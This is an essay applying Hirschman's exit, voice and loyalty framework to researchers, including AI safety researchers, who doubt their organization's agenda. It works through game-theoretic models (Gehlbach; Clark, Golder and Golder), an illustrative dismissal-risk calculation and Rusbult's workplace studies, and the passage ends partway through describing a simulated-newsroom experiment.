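# Exit, voice and loyalty among research staff who disagree with their organization's agenda

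## Exit, voice and loyalty in a research organization

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about firms, parties, schools and states, the economist Albert O. Hirschman described how people respond when an organization they depend on gets worse. Customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for improvement, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps some of them from leaving as soon as they could.

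Researchers face a version of the same choice. A research organization usually commits most of its effort to a few questions and methods, its research agenda, which can take years to succeed or fail. Some staff come to doubt the agenda before the outcome is clear. What they do next affects more than their own careers, because they are often among the few people who understand the method well enough to see where it fails. The problem is acute in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, where small groups have committed years to a single approach.

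### The Nigerian railways

Hirschman traced the book to a puzzle from one paragraph of his earlier work on development projects. Nigeria's state railway carried bulky freight, such as peanuts from the north, to ports some 800 miles away. Trucks were taking this traffic, even though a railway should easily beat them over that distance, and the railway's service stayed bad year after year. An economist would have expected the competition to force the railway to improve.

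Hirschman's explanation was that trucks had removed the pressure on Nigeria's railway to improve. The shippers who suffered most from bad service were also the most likely to make trouble for the railway's managers, but they switched to trucks instead. Losing their business might still have pushed the managers to act if they hadn't been able to draw on the public treasury. Hirschman suspected that without trucks, these customers would have stayed, got angry and forced the railway to improve. This is an interpretation of one case, and nobody could observe what would have happened without trucks. But he saw the same pattern in public schools, where the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools. Milton Friedman had recommended school vouchers because parents could then express their views directly, by withdrawing their children. Hirschman replied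 that parents would express their views more directly by stating them.

Scholars still disagree about whether easy exit generally weakens complaint. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, argues that citizens gain power when exit is easy and when it is hard, but have trouble when it is in between. A laboratory funded by one donor or a parent company resembles the railway in Hirschman's example because its money keeps coming when a skeptic leaves. But the departure of one senior researcher can stall a project, whereas a railway can easily lose one shipper among thousands.

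### From bad service to a disputed agenda

All shippers could agree that the railway's late trains were bad, though some minded more than others. A research agenda seldom gets worse in a way that everyone recognizes, so a theory that covered only falling quality would have little to offer here. When Hirschman turned to political parties and the behavior of loyal members, he replaced falling quality with growing disagreement. A change in the party's line may drive one member out and please another. Disagreement can also grow because a member has changed her mind, even if the organization has not declined.

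This makes the theory usable for research, but it also changes what counts as success. Hirschman saw exit and voice as ways for a declining organization to recover. But if a skeptic persuades her director to drop a method that would have worked after two more years, her voice has succeeded and the research is worse off. Evidence on whether researchers speak up rarely shows whether they are right.

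Ruth is a hypothetical researcher who joined a forty-person nonprofit institute straight from her doctorate. For six years she has worked on its central project, a mathematical method for predicting how a trained neural network (the kind of program behind current AI systems) will behave in untested situations. Only two other employers in the world use the method, and neither is hiring. The software she writes runs only at the institute. Over the past year she has come to think that the method will never work on networks of realistic size, because it keeps succeeding on small examples but every attempt at a larger one fails for what looks to her like the same reason. Her director attributes these failures to engineering problems.

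Ruth could leave the institute for a software company that would pay her more, but she finds that work dull, so it is a poor exit option for her. The term "exit option" covers both the best position she could get elsewhere and what it is worth to her, which may not match the salary. Leaving also has an exit price, meaning whatever she would lose beyond the job itself, such as friends at work, her standing among the people who know the method, and perhaps a payment she would get only if she stayed. *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues, 1988) groups much of this under "investment", which includes years on the job, training of no use elsewhere, unvested retirement money and friends at work. For Ruth it helps to keep these separate, because her specialized training worsens the offers she would get from other employers, while losing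 her friends is part of the exit price however good the offer.

Ruth's disagreement with the director is about a research bet, and a convincing result on a large network would end it. Suppose instead that the institute were about to assure a company that an AI system was safe to release, based on a test that Ruth knew was unfinished. Even if the system harmed no one, she would still think the institute had done wrong. Disagreements about safety or ethics generally concern what an organization owes to other people, so good results resolve them only in part.

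The difference affects the consequences of each response. A researcher can quit quietly over a doomed method without wronging anyone, but quitting quietly over a false assurance leaves other people relying on it. A dispute about method belongs in a seminar, whereas an unfinished safety test may be a matter for a regulator, and in some places the law protects the employee who reports it. The two kinds of disagreement sometimes overlap. If companies began to use the institute's method to decide which systems to release, a bad bet would become a false assurance, and Ruth's doubt would take on a moral side it lacked when the work was only research.

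### Leaving and arguing

Hirschman's dictionary entry *Exit and voice* (2008) defines exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship. A researcher may leave for a rival laboratory, a university, another field or independent work on a grant. Rusbult and colleagues also count transfers, job searches and thoughts of quitting as exit. Including transfers is useful because Ruth could move to the institute's small policy group and stop working on the agenda without leaving the organization. Thoughts of quitting fit the definition less well, because a researcher who often considers leaving but keeps working has not withdrawn, and her director has no way of knowing what she is considering.

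In the 1970 book, Hirschman defines voice as any attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs instead of escaping from it, "from faint grumbling to violent protest". For Ruth, a mild form would be an awkward question in a group meeting. Stronger forms, in increasing order, would be a memo explaining why the large cases fail, an appeal over the director's head to the board, and a public letter. These acts differ enormously in risk, but Rusbult and colleagues put talking to a supervisor and whistle-blowing in the same category, so people who have never said anything risky could score high for voice on a scale like theirs.

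Their definition of voice also includes acting to solve a problem, and research staff can do this in a way that shippers and voters cannot, by running an experiment. Ruth could design a test that the method should pass if her director is right and fail if she is right, and agree with him beforehand on what each result would mean. This looks like ordinary work to the institute, so it seems less disloyal than a memo. The test could also show that she is wrong. But she needs time and computing power to run it, and the person who grants them may be the one whose agenda she is testing.

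Voice carries more information than exit. If Ruth resigns, the director learns that something was wrong, but it might have been her pay or her commute. If she writes a memo instead, he learns what she thinks is wrong and where to look.

Hirschman's early formulations make exit and voice sound like alternatives. *Exit, Voice, and the State* described voice as complaint by someone who continues as a member or customer. The political theorist Brian Barry, reviewing Hirschman's 1970 book in 1974, objected that a member makes two decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak. A researcher who disagrees can speak up or keep silent, whether she stays or leaves. Hirschman made the same correction in his dictionary entry, which says that exit and voice are not mutually exclusive. The narrower definition of voice, which requires continued membership, would not cover a researcher who resigns in protest,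 leaving and then publicly opposing the organization's course.

### Loyalty and neglect

Hirschman cared about loyalty because it delays exit. As a member's disagreement with the organization grows, it reaches a point where someone with no attachment to the place would leave for the best alternative. A loyal member stays past that point, which gives voice more time to work. Hirschman expected loyal members to use that time, since someone who hates the thought of leaving has a strong reason to seek influence.

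So staying does not prove loyalty. If Ruth turned down a good research post elsewhere because she had helped to build the institute and thought it could still change course, that would be loyalty. If her only other offer was the dull software job, she may stay simply because the institute is the better option. Barry called loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler", something Hirschman could adjust to fit any outcome. This criticism holds whenever an observer infers attachment from staying alone. To answer it, the observer needs a separate estimate of the member's exit option and some evidence of attachment other than her staying.

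Psychologists who applied Hirschman's scheme to the workplace changed the meaning of "loyalty". Caryl Rusbult and two co-authors had already used four responses, Hirschman's three and neglect, to describe dissatisfied partners in close relationships. Farrell (1983), in *Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect as Responses to Job Dissatisfaction*, applied the four to employees using multidimensional scaling, which turns judgments of similarity into distances on a map. The resulting typology has two axes. Rusbult and colleagues class voice as active and constructive, exit as active and destructive, loyalty as passive and constructive, and neglect as passive and destructive. "Destructive" refers only to the bond between employee and employer, so a resignation that benefits both still counts as destructive. Deliberately skipping work counts as passive because "passive" refers only to the effect on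 the problem.

The loyal employee in this typology waits, hopes and speaks well of the organization. Hirschman's loyalist is more likely to write memos, although Hirschman did allow for members who suffer in silence and trust that things will improve. He also treats loyalty as a reason for behavior, whereas the psychologists treat it as a behavior. Rusbult and colleagues mention a factor analysis (a statistical search for questionnaire answers that rise and fall together) in which loyalty and exit items sat at opposite ends of one factor, and voice and neglect items at opposite ends of another. Loyalty measured this way is close to having no wish to leave. Higher loyalty scores in this tradition therefore mean more patient waiting, and a reader who takes them to mean more campaigning from within will be wrong.

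Neglect means staying while effort and interest fall. The workplace signs are lateness, absence, personal business on company time and a rising error rate. Few of these would stand out in a laboratory, where people keep odd hours and most experiments fail. If Ruth became neglectful, she would run the planned experiments but ignore a strange result that she would once have stayed late to investigate. She would skim colleagues' drafts before approving them and save her best hours for a side project, and her director could easily assume that her research was just going slowly that year.

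The whole typology describes reactions to a job that has gone bad, and the components of job satisfaction that Rusbult and colleagues list are feelings about supervision, pay and co-workers. Ruth likes her director, enjoys her colleagues' company and may be content with her pay, but she believes that their common project will fail. People may well respond to that belief as they respond to a bad boss, but studies of bad bosses cannot establish that they do.

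### Silence, defense and agreement

Silence means staying and keeping a disagreement to oneself. It is not one of the four responses, and it doesn't always fit under neglect or patient waiting. A silent researcher may work as hard as ever, so the silence is not neglect, and may expect no improvement, so it is not patient waiting.

Defense of the agenda is a change in the researcher's own attitude, in which she comes to justify the agenda, to herself or to others, out of commitment and without new evidence in its favor. Six years of work, and everything she has told funders and students about the agenda's promise, could be enough to commit her to it. The agenda may still be a good one, but her support for it no longer depends on how the research is going. Sincere agreement is different, because the researcher has looked at the failures and concluded that the director is right about the engineering.

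Researchers who silently disagree with the agenda, who have come to defend it, or who sincerely agree with it can all behave identically. Suppose Ruth presents the method at a conference and, when someone asks whether it will ever work on large networks, answers that the institute thinks so. If she silently disagrees, she has reported the institute's position accurately but believes the method won't work. If she has come to defend the agenda, she believes it will work but would struggle to name the result that changed her mind, whereas if she sincerely agrees, she can name that result.

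The difference matters to the institute because a silent skeptic still holds her objection and may voice it under a new director or in an anonymous survey. If she has talked herself out of it, a survey will show only support.

Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a researcher who supports the agenda in public is hiding her disagreement or defending a commitment. If her private notes conflict with her public statements from the same month, she is hiding disagreement. She can also say in advance which result would change her mind. If that result arrives and she finds a reason to discount it, she is more likely to be defending her commitment, though sometimes the reason is a good one. What researchers say after moving to a better job is weaker evidence than it looks, because they have new colleagues and a new agenda to be committed to, which may contribute to their low opinion of the old one.

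## How exit options affect arguing for change

A researcher's other job options partly determine whether she tells her director that a method is failing. Hirschman thought that a good exit option makes members less willing to argue for change, but also makes leaders more willing to listen when they do. Later theorists have tried to work out when each effect is stronger.

### Why an exit option can weaken voice or strengthen it

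Hirschman's simplest claim is that when people can't exit, voice is their only way to seek change. People can hardly leave a family or a state, for example, so they have to speak up if they want it to improve. He expected people to use voice more as their chances of leaving shrink, until it is the only way to alert those in charge to problems. Researchers whose field has a single employer are close to this position. But the claim covers only people who try to bring about change, and members who can't leave may also do nothing.

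Hirschman regarded voice as an art, which people lose if they never practice it. Resigning takes only a letter, but staff who want to change a research agenda have to find out who really decides, what kind of evidence has persuaded those people before and which colleagues would join them, and they can't know beforehand what will work. At an institute where unhappy staff move on within a year, hardly anyone learns these things, and the few who do take the knowledge with them.

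The members who leave first may be the ones the organization most needs to hear from, as with Nigeria's shippers. When a price rises, by contrast, the first customers to leave are those who barely thought the product worth buying. Falling quality drives out the keenest critics only if something better is available. If the only alternative is cheaper and worse, the people who care about quality stay and the indifferent ones leave.

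That condition matters a good deal for researchers because different kinds of outside offers attract different staff. If a rival institute with a sounder method began hiring, Ruth and anyone who shared her doubts would be the first to apply, and the director would be left with the people who aren't troubled by the failures. A well-paid software job attracts the staff who care least about which method is right. An institute that lost people to the rival would therefore lose its critics, while one that lost the same number each year to software jobs could keep them.

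Hirschman held that voice works better with a threat of exit behind it, whether the member states the threat or everyone understands it. A director can safely ignore an objection from someone who will plainly stay. Hirschman admitted that this was in tension with his earlier claims that exit weakens voice. He resolved the tension by arguing that the option to leave makes members less willing to develop voice but makes their voice more effective. Members will argue effectively when exit is possible but not too easy or too attractive.

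Hirschman illustrated this with political parties. In a one-party state, members have nowhere to go, and leaders ignore them. Where many parties differ only slightly, an unhappy member moves to a similar one. With two parties, members can leave, but only for a party with very different views, so Hirschman expected them to press hard from inside and leaders to pay attention. He was generalizing from broad impressions of party systems. He also gave no way to determine when leaving is neither too hard nor too easy. A research director would want to know how good an outside offer has to be before a researcher is likely to take it rather than argue for change.

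Some evidence from customers supports the idea that limited exit encourages complaint. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) modeled voice as a relational contract, an unwritten bargain that holds because both sides expect to go on dealing with each other. They predicted that voice would be more likely in concentrated markets, where a few firms have most of the business. They tested this on tweets to major US airlines and found that complaints rose when service got worse, especially where the airline ran a large share of the flights. The finding may not apply as well to research staff, who have to keep working with the director they criticize, whereas a passenger risks little by tweeting about a late plane and will probably never meet the person who reads it.

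### The loyalist's curve

In chapter 7 of his 1970 book, Hirschman drew a curve showing how much a loyal member argues as her disagreement with the organization grows. Suppose Ruth is loyal in his sense and, contrary to her actual situation, has been offered a decent research post at another institute. At first her doubts are small, and the curve rises gently. She notices that the large cases keep failing and asks about it in meetings, more often as the failures pile up.

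Ruth stays at the point where an unattached member would take the other post. Staying has begun to make her unhappy, so she puts more effort into changing the agenda, and the curve bends upward. She writes the memo, looks for allies and asks for computing time to run a decisive test. If the disagreement keeps growing, she starts to think about leaving and tells the director. Hirschman drew this threat as a sudden jump in the curve, because the same memo has more force when her resignation might follow it. She finally leaves when the disagreement becomes too great even for her loyalty.

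Hirschman suggested two measures of the strength of loyalty. Both start from the point where an unattached member would leave. One ends at the first threat of exit and the other at the exit itself. The two measures can give different results. A researcher who finds leaving unthinkable for years, then leaves within a week of first considering it, gives her director almost no warning. If a researcher makes an early threat to leave but stays for years, the director learns to discount what she says.

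The curve applies only to members who notice that something is wrong. Hirschman accepted that some loyal members might not, and he thought a severe initiation, one that makes a group hard to join, could make people slow to notice. He drew the curve without plotting data, and its upward bend is the weakest part. Nothing so far explains why reluctance to leave should make someone argue harder.

Barry (1974), in *Review Article*, objected on this point that someone who hates to leave may simply have a greater capacity to "suffer in silence". He argued that loyalty in the ordinary sense goes beyond reluctance to leave and includes a positive commitment to the group's welfare, which can lead a member to try to change the group. If Barry is right, Hirschman's curve combines two different attachments. Reluctance explains why Ruth is still at the institute after an unattached colleague would have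 left, but only commitment explains the memo. If Ruth felt only reluctance, her curve would be a flat line, because she would stay longer without saying any more than before.

### Gehlbach's bargaining model

Barry's objection is easier to assess with the benefits and drawbacks written down. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) does this with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Gehlbach wrote about a state and its citizens but intended the model for any organization whose members can leave.

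Leaders set a policy, x, from 0 to 1. Members receive x and leaders receive 1 − x, so the two sides want opposite things. At Ruth's institute, x could be the share of research effort that goes where the skeptics want it. If the members leave, they get q_C and the leaders get q_L. For a researcher, q_C is the value of her exit option minus her exit price, so any equity she would forfeit lowers it. q_L measures how well the leaders would manage without her. Gehlbach assumes that q_C and q_L add up to less than 1, so both sides can do better if the members stay. The surplus, 1 − q_C − q_L, is the total they would lose by parting.

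The members move first and choose whether to organize themselves, which is what Gehlbach mainly means by voice. Organizing lowers their utility by w. If they organize, they bargain with the leaders over x. If they don't, the leaders make a single offer, and the members accept it or leave.

One solves such a game by starting at the end. Leaders who face unorganized members offer q_C, since members would leave if offered less and leaders have no reason to offer more. Organized members can also demand part of the surplus. Gehlbach assumes an even split, though he notes that any positive share would give the same general results. Organized members therefore get q_C + (1 − q_C − q_L)/2, or (1 + q_C − q_L)/2.

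Organizing thus gains the members half the surplus and costs them w. They do it when w is below (1 − q_C − q_L)/2.

Both of Hirschman's opposing effects appear in these formulas. q_C has a plus sign in the bargained policy, so a better exit option gets more for members who have already organized, but it has a minus sign in the condition for organizing, so a better exit option also makes members less likely to organize at all. This is because leaders have to match any improvement in the exit option in full when members are unorganized. If q_C rises by 0.10, silent members gain 0.10. Organized members gain only 0.05, because the surplus shrinks by 0.10 and they lose their half of that amount.

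The table works through five cases in which organizing costs 0.25.

| Members' payoff from leaving (q_C) | Leaders' payoff if members leave (q_L) | Organizing pays if it costs less than | What members do | Policy (x) | Members' payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | organize | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.275 | organize | 0.525 | 0.275 |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.225 | stay silent | 0.35 | 0.35 |
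| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | stay silent | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | stay silent | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With q_L at 0.20, members whose exit is worth only 0.10 organize. They obtain a policy of 0.45 and a net payoff of 0.20 once organizing is accounted for, twice what they would have got by staying silent. Members whose exit is worth 0.50 stay silent and do much better, because their position is strong enough that the leaders have to offer them 0.50 to keep them. Gehlbach uses the difference between voice and influence to settle a dispute between Hirschman and the political scientists who say that owners of mobile capital gain a louder voice from being able to move it abroad. The owners gain better treatment, and they may get it without saying anything.

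In the middle rows, when q_C rises from 0.25 to 0.35, the members stop organizing and the policy drops from 0.525 to 0.35. The members are still better off because they no longer bear the burden of organizing. But a funder who wants the institute to abandon a bad method cares about the policy, which has moved the wrong way. If members stay silent, the policy doesn't return to 0.525 until their exit option is worth that much. A modest improvement in researchers' outside offers could make them happier but make the agenda harder to change.

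In the last row, the members' exit is worth 0.10, as in the first, but the leaders would get 0.60 without them. If the members organized, they would obtain 0.25, but the effort would use up all of it, so they accept 0.10. Hirschman concentrated on what leaving is worth to the member, but here it also matters how much leaving would hurt the leaders. Gehlbach's example is Russia in the 1990s, where many workers quietly put up with long delays in their wages. The delays were concentrated among employers that dominated the local labor market and had little to fear if workers left, so the workers could expect little from a confrontation.

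Ruth's specialized training lowers q_C, because few employers want it, and q_L, because few people could replace her. If the project would stall without her, she belongs in the first row, where poor alternatives lead to argument. If the institute's one donor would keep paying whether or not the project advanced, the director could lose her without much trouble, and she belongs in the last row. A researcher's poor alternatives are therefore not enough to predict whether she will speak up.

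Gehlbach also lets leaders make exit and voice harder or easier before members decide. Leaders always gain from making voice harder, for instance by threatening to dismiss people who speak up. Making exit less attractive lets them offer members less, but it also makes members more likely to organize. In the table, the leaders' own payoff rises from 0.475 to 0.65 when q_C goes from 0.25 to 0.35, because the members fall silent. A director may therefore benefit from helping a persistent critic get a better offer elsewhere, even if the critic never takes it.

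### Loyalty as a tax on exit or a subsidy to voice

Gehlbach answers Barry by modeling loyalty in two possible ways. Loyalty may discourage exit, as in Hirschman's account, because loyal members feel bad about leaving, which lowers q_C. Or it may encourage voice, which is closer to what Barry meant by commitment. Loyal members then find it easier to organize, so w falls.

Suppose that loyalty lowers q_C from 0.35 to 0.25 while q_L stays at 0.20 and w at 0.25. The members begin to organize and the policy improves from 0.35 to 0.525, as Hirschman predicted. But the members are worse off, because the effort of organizing (w) leaves them with 0.275 instead of 0.35. Now suppose that the leaders can easily spare them, with q_L at 0.60, and that loyalty lowers q_C from 0.30 to 0.10. The members stay silent with or without loyalty, and the policy falls from 0.30 to 0.10. These are the people Barry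 had in mind, and the leaders are taking advantage of their attachment.

A subsidy to voice, by contrast, can benefit both members and their cause if it is large enough to make them organize. With q_C at 0.35 and q_L at 0.20, members who face a cost of 0.25 stay silent. If loyalty lowers the cost to 0.15, they organize and obtain a policy of 0.575, which leaves them with 0.425 after the cost. If it lowered the cost only to 0.24, they would still stay silent, because the cost of organizing would exceed the gain.

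Hirschman and Barry can therefore both be right, about different members or even about the same member. Ruth might dread leaving her friends, which makes it harder to quit, and also feel that she owes the institute an honest argument, which makes the memo easier to write. A questionnaire about how attached she feels would mix the dread with the sense of obligation. Workplace scales that define loyalty as patient waiting probably measure reluctance to leave more than obligation to speak up.

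Gehlbach suggests using what members get to tell whether loyalty acts as a tax or a subsidy. It acts as a tax if attached members receive poor treatment, and as a subsidy if they merely speak up more. This test would be hard to apply in practice because poor treatment also weakens attachment, so the members whom leaders have exploited most may no longer report much loyalty by the time anyone asks.

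### If leaders ignore the objection

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) presents a rival game with much less hopeful conclusions for members with poor alternatives. It starts after the leaders have taken something worth 1 from a member. She can leave, which is worth E to her, accept the loss, which is worth 0, or object, which lowers her payoff by c. If she objects, the leaders either return what they took or ignore her, in which case she decides whether to stay or leave. Her staying is worth L to the leaders.

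If the leaders expect her to stay even when ignored, they have no reason to give in, because they can keep both her and what they took. If they expect her to leave, ignoring her brings them 1 and giving in brings them L, so they give in only when L is greater than 1. She can work this out beforehand, so with c at 0.25 she objects only when leaving is worth more than 0 but no more than 0.75, and only to leaders who need her. Above 0.75 she prefers to leave at once, even if an objection would have succeeded. At 0 or below she says nothing. This report calls that response silence, while Clark and colleagues call it loyalty, although they mean only that she is powerless to do anything else.

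This partly confirms Hirschman's middle ground, in which voice needs an exit option that is real but not too good. But the two models disagree about members with the worst exit options. In Gehlbach's model, members organize even when leaving is worth nothing to them, and they would obtain 0.40 with q_C at 0, q_L at 0.20 and w at 0.25. In the other game, a member whose exit is worth no more than staying gets nothing and never speaks.

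The two models disagree because they assume different outcomes after a refusal. When bargaining fails in Gehlbach's model, both sides get what they would get if the members left, which the leaders want to avoid. In the game of Clark and colleagues, a member with no credible threat of exit goes back to work, and the leaders know she will. So it matters what Ruth would do if the director rejected her memo. If the software job is worse for her than another year on a doomed method, she will keep working, and the director knows it. He can't count on that from five skeptics who would all stop work on the project, even if none of them has a good offer.

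Clark and colleagues also explain why powerful members may be hard to spot. In an extended version of their game, leaders first decide whether to take anything from members, and they leave alone those whom they need and who could credibly leave, so these members never have to object. They give the example of the Wallenberg family, which reportedly controlled 40 percent of the Swedish stock market in the late 1990s and seldom drew attention to itself. A laboratory's most sought-after researcher may likewise have no record of dissent because the director gives her computing time before she asks. Gehlbach similarly concludes from his own model that leaders' decisions reveal more than a count of complaints and departures. Anyone who studies dissent through memos and resignations will miss both this researcher and the colleague who has given up.

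### People who differ and people who don't know

In Gehlbach's model, nobody leaves because the leaders always offer members enough to stay. The leaders can do this because all members are identical and the leaders know exactly what leaving is worth to them. Gehlbach also assumes that members manage to organize whenever doing so would make them all better off. He says these are simplifications, and he uses the collapse of East Germany, which had puzzled Hirschman, to show what they leave out.

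For decades, exit had weakened voice in East Germany. East Germans who reached the West automatically became citizens and already spoke the language, so they gained more by leaving than Poles or Hungarians did. Even after the Berlin Wall went up, at least 10,000 people a year emigrated to West Germany. The government also pushed some of its loudest critics to leave and kept protest dangerous for everyone else. This fits the model's account of leaders who encourage exit to reduce voice, except that the critics actually left, which can happen only if members differ and the leaders are glad to lose some of them.

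In 1989 Hungary opened its border with the West, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. Those who stayed behind filled the streets, although the condition for organizing implies that a better exit should reduce protest. Gehlbach offers several explanations. The risk of protesting may have fallen even faster than the difficulty of leaving, because the Soviet Union had stopped intervening to protect its allies. The new leaders may have been more afraid of the exodus than the old ones, which would lower q_L and give the remaining citizens more to bargain for. Or the departures may have shown people that the state could no longer hold its citizens and that their neighbors were as unhappy as they were.

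These changes came within months of each other, so one case can't separate their effects. But Gehlbach cites Pfaff and Kim's comparison of East German localities, which fits the idea that departures inform the people who stay. More emigration went with more protest where few people had left, but with less protest where many had. Similarly, one respected skeptic's resignation from a research group may show the others that they were not alone in their doubts, but if six resign, there may be nobody left to argue for change.

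Organizing is also harder than it is in the model. Whoever writes the memo bears most of the burden, while every skeptic benefits if it works, so each has a reason to wait for a colleague to write it. Gehlbach suggests that the members could instead be read as already a group, with w as only the cost of opening negotiations. This reading fits a forty-person institute better than a country, but it still doesn't describe a researcher who takes her doubts to her director alone.

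Full information is the assumption in Gehlbach's model that fits a dispute about research least well. His leaders and members both know what every policy will bring them, and they fight over the shares. Ruth and her director disagree about whether the method works. He gains little from a method that fails, so if her test convinced him, he might change course without being threatened. Gehlbach acknowledges that voice can carry useful information, but he thinks some conflict of interest has to remain, since otherwise leaders could simply ask their members how things were going. Some conflict surely remains at the institute, because the director has promised this method to donors and his reputation depends on it. The less he has at stake, the more a memo can achieve through its evidence alone, and the evidence is just as strong when its author has nowhere else to work.

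## Why researchers with few alternatives may stay silent

Ruth might never write her memo if she had no other job to go to, even though its evidence would be the same. Her director could dismiss her for it, let her contract lapse or move her to work that nobody wants, and any of these would hurt her more than it would hurt a colleague with a good offer elsewhere. Neither of the game-theoretic models includes this risk. In Gehlbach's model, the burden of organizing doesn't depend on how much leaving is worth to members. In Clark and colleagues' game, the powerless member stays silent because her leaders would ignore her, not because she fears losing her job.

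### The risk of dismissal

The following calculation, which is this report's own illustration, adds the missing drawback. A skeptical researcher can stay silent, speak or leave. Silence is worth s to her, and leaving is worth q after subtracting anything she loses by going. Speaking takes effort and strains relations, which together reduce its value to her by c. It has probability p of changing the agenda, which is worth g to her, and probability r of leading the director to dismiss her, in which case she has to leave. Speaking is therefore worth (1 − r)s + rq + pg − c.

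Speaking up is worth more to a researcher than staying silent or leaving when q, the value of leaving, lies between s − (pg − c)/r and s + (pg − c)/(1 − r). Here s is the value of staying silent, p is the chance that speaking up succeeds, g is the gain if it does, c is the loss from speaking up whether or not it succeeds, and r is the risk of dismissal. If s = 50, g = 40, p = 0.25, c = 4 and r = 0.2, speaking up brings an expected gain of 10 and a loss of 4, leaving aside the risk of dismissal, and the range runs from 20 to 57.5.

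| Value of leaving (q) | Value of silence | Value of speaking | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 58 | leaves |
| 55 | 50 | 57 | speaks |
| 40 | 50 | 54 | speaks |
| 15 | 50 | 49 | stays silent |

When the value of the researcher's exit option falls from 60 to 55, she argues instead of leaving, as Hirschman expected. But when it falls from 40 to 15, she stays silent instead of arguing, because dismissal would now leave her 35 worse off rather than 10. A one-in-five chance of dismissal therefore means an expected loss of 7 instead of 2, which is more than the 6 she otherwise expects to gain from arguing.

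If r = 0, the lower limit disappears. A researcher whose director can't or won't punish her speaks whenever leaving is worth less than 56, however bad her alternatives are. With r at 0.1, she would speak even if leaving were worth nothing, but at 0.5 she speaks only if leaving is worth at least 38. Her choice depends on the risk she perceives, so even a director who would never fire a critic may have a silent staff if they all remember a colleague who complained and was gone by the end of the month.

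Poor alternatives also affect which doubts reach the director. With q at 40, the researcher speaks if she thinks her chance of changing the agenda is above 15 percent, but with q at 15 it has to be above 27.5 percent. Few people are that confident in an objection when they first think of it. The director is therefore likely to hear about the problem only after the institute has spent more money on the method.

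In this calculation, a researcher may stay silent for reasons unrelated to fear. If p is below 0.1, speaking up isn't worth even the effort, however good her exit options are. A researcher whose director has brushed off three memos may have excellent offers elsewhere and still say nothing until she accepts one.

The calculation counts the change in the agenda as a gain even if she loses her job, which suits someone who cares about the research for its own sake. If she would value the change only while she worked there, and her chance of winning the argument did not affect her risk of dismissal, the range would shrink to between 30 and 55.

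Directors can also punish critics without firing them. Ruth's director could cut her computing time or leave her off the next paper. A researcher with a good exit option would limit her loss by leaving, while one without would have to put up with it. Suppose the sidelined job is worth 30 and the risk of being sidelined is 0.4. For a researcher whose exit is worth 40, speaking is worth 52, so she speaks. For one whose exit is worth 15, speaking is worth 48, so she doesn't. Being sidelined is better for her than being dismissed, but she stays silent because it is twice as likely. At a risk of 0.2, she would have spoken.

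### When members can't threaten to leave

Hirschman saw a related problem in groups that can impose severe penalties for leaving. His examples included families, religious communities, nations, gangs and totalitarian parties, and the penalties ranged from losing lifelong friends to death. Members of such groups may not even threaten to leave, because the group might punish the threat as severely as the act. They can still complain, but leaders are less likely to pay attention without the threat of exit.

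Hirschman distinguished groups that punish only exit from those that also punish voice. A family, for example, can make leaving painful yet tolerate a lot of argument. He thought such groups had lasted better than those that repressed both. Leaving a research institute is far less painful, but the same distinction applies. If Ruth would lose her friends by leaving but nothing by criticizing the method, she has good reason to criticize it. But if criticism could get her dismissed, she could lose her friends that way too.

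An exit price can silence a researcher in two ways. It makes dismissal worse, which the calculation already covers by lowering q. It can also make her argument less likely to succeed. Suppose she received a signing bonus that she must repay if she resigns but not if the director dismisses her. Dismissal would hurt her no more than before. But once the director remembers the bonus, he stops worrying that she will resign, and p falls from 0.25 to 0.15. Speaking is now best only if her position outside the institute after a dismissal would be worth between 40 and 52.5 to her. If it would be worth 30, she now stays silent, though she would have spoken before.

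A researcher who would lose a lot by leaving may also have a stronger reason to speak. Someone who expects to spend another ten years on the agenda gains more from correcting it than someone who will leave soon. If g rises from 40 to 60 in the original example, the lower limit falls below zero, and she speaks however poor her exit option is. The calculation can't show which of these effects is larger in real organizations.

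### Students, telephone workers and a simulated newsroom

Rusbult and colleagues expected good alternatives to encourage voice as well as exit, since an employee with somewhere to go has more reason to act and more power when she does. They expected employees with poor alternatives to wait or neglect their work. They also expected investment, which accounts for much of what an employee loses by leaving, to encourage voice, because people with more to lose have more reason to repair the job they have. Ruth has poor alternatives and a large investment, so the two predictions conflict in her case.

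They began with 128 psychology students at the University of Kentucky, who read about an employee whose supervisor had started giving arbitrary and inconsistent instructions. The employee had another job offer, which was for challenging, well-paid work in some versions and dull, poorly paid work in others. The students rated how they would respond in the employee's place. On a nine-point scale, voice averaged 6.75 with the good offer and 6.21 with the poor one. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in twenty (F = 5.64, p < 0.05).

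The job offer had a much larger effect on exit, which averaged 5.65 with the good offer and 2.44 with the poor one. Voice was the most popular response in both groups, perhaps because the supervisor was imaginary and participants risked nothing by saying they would speak up.

For the second study, Rusbult and colleagues mailed questionnaires to 864 union members at a large communications utility, and 473 replied. Employees with better alternatives again reported more voice (coefficient 0.276, p < 0.01). With satisfaction and investment held constant, an employee one standard deviation above average on alternatives scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on voice. Employees with more investment also reported more voice (coefficient 0.164). An employee in Ruth's position, one standard deviation below average on alternatives and one above on investment, would therefore score only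 about 0.11 standard deviations below average on voice. Together, satisfaction, investment and alternatives explained about 8 percent of the variation in voice, compared with a third of the variation in exit.

A survey taken at one time can't show that having alternatives caused people to speak up. People who are confident enough to argue with a supervisor may also be confident of finding another job. Union members in the United States usually have some protection against arbitrary dismissal, which puts them close to the case where r = 0 and, by the calculation, good alternatives are no extra reason to speak. If alternatives did encourage voice at this company, the threat of exit is a more likely explanation than the fear of dismissal.

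The third study came closer to real behavior. Rusbult and colleagues paid 80 students five dollars each to spend two hours in a simulated newsroom, decoding reporters' shorthand. Over three sessions the work became harder and the supervisor's written comments became ruder, ending with "Are you awake!" The students knew they could switch to another task afterwards, which some expected to pay about $4.35 and others about $2.90.

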